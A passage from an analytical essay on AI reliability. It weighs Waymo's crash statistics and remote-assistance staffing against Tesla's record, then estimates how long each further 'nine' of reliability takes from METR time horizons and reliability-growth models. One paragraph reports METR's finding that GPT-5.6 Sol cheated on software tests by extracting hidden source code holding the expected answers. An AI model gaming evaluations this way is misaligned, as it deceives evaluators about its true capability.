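Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports three objections to Waymo's figures. The cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped, the number of severe crashes is small, and most of the data come from Waymo or its partners.

Waymo tries to deal with the first by using human crash records from the same counties, excluding freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo opened to the public in Denver only in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so the data don't yet cover a snowy winter.

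The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the human benchmark. People have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo therefore has 90 percent fewer injury crashes than people in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, although its own rate is similar in both cities. Comparing Waymo in San Francisco with people in Phoenix would be unfair, but Waymo would still have about 66 percent fewer injury crashes.

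Waymo estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo would have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent. Waymo's injury count is also lower because its cars sometimes drive with nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 percent. These objections don't come close to removing the difference.

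The second objection matters most for single cities. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had 1.2 over the same distance. A driver with that average would have none about 30 percent of the time, so the Atlanta result is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Across all cities, Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where typical drivers would have had 58, a gap far too large to be chance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate implied nine crashes, that would still be about 85 percent fewer than typical drivers would have had.

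Outside researchers can check the raw data, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and publishes the files it uses. Journals have reviewed the method, and Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, says in Waymo's announcement that the consistent results across cities support its conclusions. But Waymo chooses the benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers. A city deciding whether to replace sober professional taxi drivers would need a stricter one, and Waymo says that no public data exist for such drivers.

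### Making the job easier

Waymo was able to start a business without automating all of driving. It chose where its cars would drive, kept people available to help them, and had the cars normally stop when they ran into trouble.

Waymo's service areas still cover only a small part of the country, and regulators control how quickly they grow. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area in November 2025, according to a Waymo filing, but the state's Public Utilities Commission didn't approve passenger service there until mid-August 2026. Once it has permission and a working service, Waymo can expand quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week. Waymo can also cut back service, as it did in 2026 when it stopped using freeways for more than two months. Hubbard thinks this may explain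 why rides fell during the summer.

When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it sends a request for advice to remote staff, and it can reject the advice they give. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff can move a stopped car forward at two miles per hour to clear a lane, but that they had never done so outside training.

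If the cars drove four million miles a week and stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, as they did in California later in the year, the 70 people would handle about 19,600 requests a week, or one every 36 minutes for each person on duty. The company therefore needs far fewer people than a taxi firm, not counting those who clean, charge and repair the cars.

The requests don't arrive evenly, however. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dark traffic lights and asked for confirmation at the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed its answers and added to congestion. Requests per mile also stayed flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, while collisions per mile fell by about 40 percent. If requests per mile stay flat, Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles, however safe they become.

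People can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject bad advice, but it didn't in this case. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. The California figures now show how often this happens for Waymo in that state.

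If a car loses contact with the remote staff, it tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over. This works most of the time because a parked car is rarely dangerous. But Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while it was pulling over, and a stopped car can block an ambulance or a lane of fast traffic, so the stopping procedure needs its own testing.

### Tesla's smaller record

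Waymo's cars use lasers, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and on software that it trains with driving data from its customers' cars. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving programme, told Patel that Waymo had an early start because it could fit so many sensors, but that Tesla's strategy would scale better.

The evidence so far favours Waymo over Tesla. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In February 2026 the news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million miles. Waymo had about 6 collisions of any kind per million miles in California in the summer of 2025. The comparison is uncertain because Tesla's mileage is an estimate and the two companies drove on different roads. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could also plausibly be anywhere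 from 10 to 29 per million miles, and Waymo's rate in California between April and June was about 10. However, most of Tesla's miles had an employee on board who could intervene, so its software alone might have done worse.

Markey's office found that Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which Waymo says its staff don't do. Tesla also sells software called Full Self-Driving to ordinary owners, who must supervise it constantly. This software has spread much further than Tesla's robotaxis, as the nines argument predicts, because a driver who is watching can make up for many of its mistakes.

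### Is driving solved?

Karpathy doesn't think self-driving is finished. In October 2025 he told Patel that Waymo had very few cars and lost money on them. He said more people were involved than riders might expect, so the companies had moved the person from the driver's seat to somewhere out of sight. He will consider self-driving finished when it is so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

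Other sceptics doubt that the technology works because many companies gave up and Waymo's fleet is far smaller than its early deals allowed for. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and Waymo stopped work on trucks in 2023. In 2018 Waymo had made deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 cars in service.

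Waymo's growth since then partly addresses this. Its fleet grew by about 80 percent in the following year, and it expanded from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities in October. Its crash rates stayed low in each city with enough miles to measure. One remote worker covers 43 cars, so the claim that people secretly drive them also looks weak.

The objection about money has held up better. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo took in $372 million between July and September 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, Infobae reports. That division has other businesses, so we can't tell how much of the loss is Waymo's. In California, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of their miles, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, roughly one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive.

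By Karpathy's standard, driving is far from solved, but Waymo has automated the job of carrying passengers around selected parts of selected cities, with occasional help. Anyone asking when AI will take over a kind of work should decide whether they mean meeting a standard like Karpathy's or doing a limited version of the job, because in driving the limited version came first and may be decades ahead.

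The slow spread since 2020 is also hard to explain by reliability alone. Waymo's researchers reported in late 2023 that its cars had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. Expanding the service still required permits, maps, depots and expensive cars, which would have caused some delay even if the cars had never crashed. Reliability does account for some of the delay, because a good record in Phoenix doesn't prove that the cars can handle snow in Denver.

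### How far driving resembles other work

Patel gave Karpathy three reasons why AI might take over office work faster than driving. The first is that self-driving teams spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down another road. Language models already have much of that ability. Using one in a new job might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

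Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models could do without further work. He accepted that they are more general than driving software, but said they still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone has to fill. Waymo opened in several cities within months of the interview, which supports Patel's point about cities. But a hospital differs from a law firm more than Phoenix differs from Atlanta, and Karpathy also said that driving is a single task, while software engineering covers far more. The failures in the freelance projects described earlier suggest that models still can't do some kinds of work at all.

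Patel's second reason is response time. A car has to react in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model that can drive it. An AI that reviews contracts can run a much larger model, take several minutes, and check its answer or vote among several answers. Karpathy mostly agreed, but expected speed to matter in office work too, once AI does it on a large scale and computing power is scarce. The extra time probably matters a great deal for reliability, because the easiest ways to add nines, voting and retries, depend on it.

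The third reason is that every robotaxi needs a car, while a firm can run another copy of a language model for the price of the computing. Karpathy readily agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." Since cost and equipment explain part of Waymo's slow spread, office AI will probably spread faster than robotaxis have once it is reliable enough.

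Karpathy added that law, insurance and public attitudes would slow other kinds of AI as well. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and he expects AI in other industries to meet similar resistance.

Some office work is harder to automate than driving because it can't be stopped safely partway through. A car that is unsure can usually pull over, and much office work can be paused even more safely, since an invoice can wait until morning. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished with a few errors, and an AI that answers emergency calls can't stop responding while it waits for advice. Such jobs need a system reliable enough to finish what it starts, or a person ready to take over at once.

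Crashes are also easy to notice. The police record them, cars detect them, and the law requires companies to report them, so Waymo could compare its cars with millions of human drivers. Nobody keeps a similar record of bad legal advice or accounting errors, and clients may not discover the errors for years, if ever. Even if a firm's AI does this work better than its staff, the firm may have trouble proving it.

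On the other hand, the human standard is usually lower in other high-stakes work. People drive 8.2 miles without an injury crash about 99.997 percent of the time, or 4.5 nines, whereas many of the human error rates given earlier for diagnosis, drug doses and audits amount to between one and two nines. The units differ, so the comparison is inexact, but an AI that only has to match people at those jobs may need several fewer nines than a self-driving car did.

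## Estimating how long each further nine will take

By its own disengagement reports, Waymo gained about 1.4 nines in five years, or roughly one every three and a half years. AI for office work may improve faster, and a firm deciding whether to wait for it needs to estimate when it will be reliable enough. But nobody has a long record of language models working at 99.9 percent reliability, so any estimate has to start from the lower success rates that researchers can measure and assume how the higher ones relate to them.

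### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's time horizons are the usual starting point. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 percent success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

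METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Raising its success rate from 50 to 80 percent meant giving it tasks about a tenth as long. The ratio between the two horizons varies a lot across models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
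| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later estimate | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 4 h | at least 4 |

The later pair of figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), dates from March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow. The 80 percent figure for Mythos Preview is from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

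The newest figures are also the least certain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so few tasks can show the limits of a model that can do most of the others. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. If horizons double every four months, those two estimates are a year and a half of progress apart.

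METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because, as Kwa explained, its benchmark is too small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the extra tasks needed would have to be very short and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble those at 50 and 80 percent, which have been very similar.

### From horizons to months per nine

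The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposes the simplest way to get from one success rate to another. He assumes that an AI runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work that a task contains. It then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through each hour in turn. With a 50 percent horizon of h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

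p = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task it completes with probability p is

t = h × log₂(1/p)

When the error rate is small, log₂(1/p) is about 1.44 times the error rate. At a fixed horizon, cutting the error rate tenfold therefore means cutting the task length tenfold. To do tasks of the original length at the lower error rate, the AI needs a horizon ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10, and takes about 13 months at four months per doubling. Ord used the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper and got about two years per nine.

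METR's own curve gives a slower forecast. It has a second parameter, β, for how steeply success falls with length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80 percent success, (1 − p)/p is 1/4. For Opus 4.5, (1/4)^(1/β) must therefore equal the ratio of its 80 percent horizon to its 50 percent horizon, which is 27 minutes to 289 minutes, so 1/β is about 1.71. At high reliability, (1 − p)/p is almost the same as the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold shortens the tasks the AI can do by a factor of 10^1.71, or about 51. Its horizon must double about 5.7 times to get back to the original task length, which takes about 23 months.

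The constant-risk rule fits Opus 4.5 badly, since it implies an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes and METR measured 27. Ord has since given it up. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a new analysis in which every model's risk per minute falls as a task goes on. That analysis uses a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

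p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is the constant-risk rule when κ is 1, and the risk declines when κ is below 1. For most AI models κ is around 0.6. Fitting both of Opus 4.5's horizons requires a κ of about 0.48, which means each nine takes seven doublings, or 28 months.

The three curves imply very different things about what Opus 4.5 could do reliably.

| Success rate | Constant risk | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
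|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Nobody does a useful task in an eighth of a second, so the bottom row isn't realistic. The formulas are extrapolating far beyond the two success rates that went into them. Ord reports that the Weibull and METR curves fit METR's full data about equally well, but their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 20. He slightly favours the Weibull but calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

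The speed of progress is also disputed. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 131 days since 2023, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The next table shows how many months each nine takes at three doubling times.

| Horizons double every | Constant risk | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
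|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 17 | 21 |
| 4 months | 13 | 23 | 28 |
| 7 months | 23 | 40 | 49 |

Suppose a firm wants an AI with a 99.9 percent success rate on eight-hour tasks like METR's. If time horizons double every four months, starting from Opus 4.5's, the firm would wait until spring 2029 under constant risk, late 2031 under METR's curve, and autumn 2032 under the Weibull curve. If 99 percent were enough, the dates would be early 2028, late 2029 and mid-2030.

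On all three curves, each later nine takes the same number of doublings, and so the same time. This result follows from the shape of the curves at the very short end, where nobody has checked them, so it is weak support for Karpathy's march of nines. Karpathy was also talking about equal work, not equal time. If a developer's spending doubles every year and a nine takes 23 months, each nine costs nearly four times as much as the one before.

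### How much the slope can move

The 23-month estimate depends almost entirely on β, which METR can't measure well, as the ratios in the first table show. The same algebra gives 2.4 doublings per nine, or about 10 months, with the later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at least 13 months with those for Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.5 figures used for the estimate predate METR's correction, so that model's curve is probably too shallow and 23 months too long. But Opus 4.6, which METR analyzed after the correction, still gives about 22 months.

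A few silly mistakes on easy tasks cause much of the trouble. Under METR's curve, a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so when one does, the whole curve has to flatten to fit the failure. METR tested this by counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A nine would then take about 14 months at most.

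Among the alternatives METR tried, a curve with a single slope for all models best predicted results on held-out tasks. Based on METR's figures for Opus 4.6, that slope means each further nine takes about four doublings, or 16 months. This is probably the best estimate METR's data can support, but it is still an extrapolation from a task suite too small to establish even 99 percent reliability.

In one of the other alternatives, METR multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, reasoning that people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts and AI may do the same. If a model really has a 99.5% ceiling, it can't reach three nines on any task, however short, and longer horizons won't help. The model would have to make fewer slips, or checks would have to catch them, and horizon trends don't show how quickly either will happen.

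### Compute, repairs and rare cases

Other fields have their own models of how errors decline, and these don't rely on task length. In machine learning, the error rate often falls as a power of the resources that go into training. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found this for training data in translation, speech recognition and image classification. If compute works the same way, the error rate e after training with compute C is

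e = c × C^(−a)

where c and a are constants. Each nine then takes 10^(1/a) times as much compute as the last. If a is 1, that is ten times as much; if a is 0.5, it is 100 times; and if a is 0.25, it is 10,000 times. A developer who quadrupled its compute every year would need 3.3 years per nine in the middle case. The time per nine is constant as long as the budget keeps growing at that rate, and a developer whose budget stops growing gets no further nines from compute. Hestness and colleagues also describe a final stage where the curve levels off, because some of the remaining error comes from faults in the data.

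Engineers who develop hardware have a similar rule. In 1964 James Duane, of General Electric, plotted the failure records of several kinds of machine against their total testing time, with both on logarithmic scales, and got roughly straight lines. Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, turned this into a statistical model in the 1970s. The total number of failures after T hours of testing is

N(T) = λ × T^b

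and the failure rate at that point is λ × b × T^(b−1). If b is below 1, the machine is getting more reliable because engineers repair each fault they find. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 0.5, which would be a good result for hardware. The machine fails once in ten hours after 25 hours of testing, once in 100 hours after 2,500, and once in 1,000 hours after 250,000. Each nine takes 100 times as much testing as the one before.

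One machine would take more than 28 years to run for 250,000 hours. 1,000 copies of an AI could do it in about ten days, if the firm has enough realistic work for them and someone to spot the failures. Reliability growth in software may therefore be limited by the number of failures people can recognise and fix, not by hours of testing. Pan and colleagues recommend applying growth models to AI and counting retraining or a change in permissions as the repair. But Duane's rule assumes that a repair removes one fault and adds none, whereas a retrained model may lose some abilities as it gains others. A firm that switches to a new model should start a new curve.

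Duane's rule is what you would expect when failures have a long tail, with a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. Suppose the most common fault in a system spoils one task in 10, the second spoils one in 40, the third spoils one in 90, and the nth spoils one in 10n². Engineers fix the faults in that order.

| Faults fixed | Remaining error rate | How often the last fault fixed had occurred |
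|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95% | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million tasks |

Each nine takes ten times as many repairs as the one before, which matches the harsher of the two workplace rules that Kelly reported. The team also has to run 100 times as many tasks before it is likely to see the faults it needs to fix, as in Duane's model with b at 0.5. If there are more rare faults than in this example, later nines take even longer.

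A general improvement in the model can raise reliability faster than this calculation implies, because a better model may get thousands of rare cases right without anyone having found them. That is the main reason to expect language models to become reliable faster than self-driving cars did in the 2010s. A better model doesn't help with errors that have nothing to do with ability, such as those caused by an unusual rule at one firm that appears in no document the AI can read.

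### When easy and hard tasks share a curve

Tasks of the same length can vary widely in difficulty, which affects what the horizon forecasts mean. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate across such a mix improves slowly, because the tasks that the AI nearly always fails keep the error rate up however good it gets at the others.

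Zhao (2026) works out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon or less, METR's curve can't show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. This is because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, gives the same curve as risk that declines. The result weakens Ord's reasons for giving up his original model. He had partly anticipated this problem in a remark about mixtures in the first essay.

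Under certain assumptions, repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between these explanations. If a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, the difference lies mainly between tasks. Zhao estimates from METR's records that, for any one task, the risk more likely rises with length than falls. For the typical model in the newer data, the estimate implies that cutting the error rate on a given task tenfold requires a horizon only about 4.6 times as long. If better models improve on every task by the same factor, each further nine takes 2.2 doublings, or nine months, compared with 23 months for the average over all tasks.

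A firm that can identify the tasks an AI already does well might therefore get its nines sooner than the headline forecasts suggest. The nine-month figure is only a hint, though, because Zhao's method assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty, and the data aren't enough to confirm either assumption. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on, he found no clear result for any of the ten leading models in the newer data.

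Studies of agents at work also disagree about whether the error rate rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tests agents on business decisions, reports that it does and advises firms to budget for shorter runs than a constant error rate would allow. In experiments that *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites, earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first, but a model in its reasoning mode was about as accurate after 100 turns as at the start. If better models recover from their own mistakes, long tasks may become reliable sooner than short-task error rates suggest.

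### Slower progress on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, and the people METR timed had no more prior knowledge of each task than a new hire would, so an employee who knew the project would need less time. Some AI companies have published success rates for their own work, which are much lower than the benchmarks suggest.

Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap equals 20 months of progress, and a firm should add that to any date it takes from METR's curve. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent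 horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November allows a rough check. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's success rates for agents working on their own. The last two come from fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to those rates, assuming a typical task length of about three hours in the first group and six in the second.

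| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon barely moved. If this pattern is real, the AI got much better at tasks it used to fail but hardly more dependable on tasks it could already do, as we would expect from the nines argument. The pattern also matches the Princeton researchers' finding that accuracy rose faster than reliability.

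The calculation uses two success rates below 50 percent to estimate the horizon at 80 percent, so a small change in either rate would alter the answer. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. The type of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for running finished models.

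On METR's tests, reliability lagged and then caught up. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the 50 percent horizon grew about fivefold while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled. A few months later, Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of four hours, nine times that of Opus 4.5. Changes to METR's tasks and method account for part of the jump, but a forecast made in late 2025 by extending the slow 80 percent trend would have been far too low by the spring.

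*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Horizon forecasts are of little use for jobs like that, because an AI that fails every time hasn't yet reached the first nine.

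### Whether AI will speed up its own progress

The main argument for faster progress is that AI can do AI research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

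Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

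Forecasters should avoid counting this speed-up twice. Seven months divided by 1.9 is 3.7 months, close to the four-month doubling time used above. That doubling time may already include the help AI has given so far, so only further acceleration should shorten the forecasts.

A speedup in progress could bring further nines much sooner. If horizons now double in four months and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, METR's curve for Opus 4.5 implies that the next nine takes 18 months, the one after it 10, and the one after that 5. But by the same formula an AI would gain an unlimited number of nines within 40 months, so something has to slow the process down before then. The need to find rare failures in real work could plausibly do so, because faster researchers still have to wait for those failures to happen.

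By the break-even rule, an AI may only have to match people, who don't complete long tasks 99.9 percent of the time either. In METR's original data, the people tested succeeded at only about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest task on which AI is more reliable than a person. It finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. It estimates that AI will match people in about 2026 or 2027, with a lot of uncertainty. But the people METR tested were contractors working on unfamiliar problems, and a hospital or bank would compare the AI with experienced staff.

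Forecasters have a poor record even at predicting 50 percent horizons. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. If she was wrong by a factor of two, the date for any given task moves by only one doubling, or about four months. The slope matters far more. Using the ratio from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's later estimate instead of Opus 4.5's moves the date for 99.9 percent success on eight-hour tasks from late 2031 to the summer of 2028.
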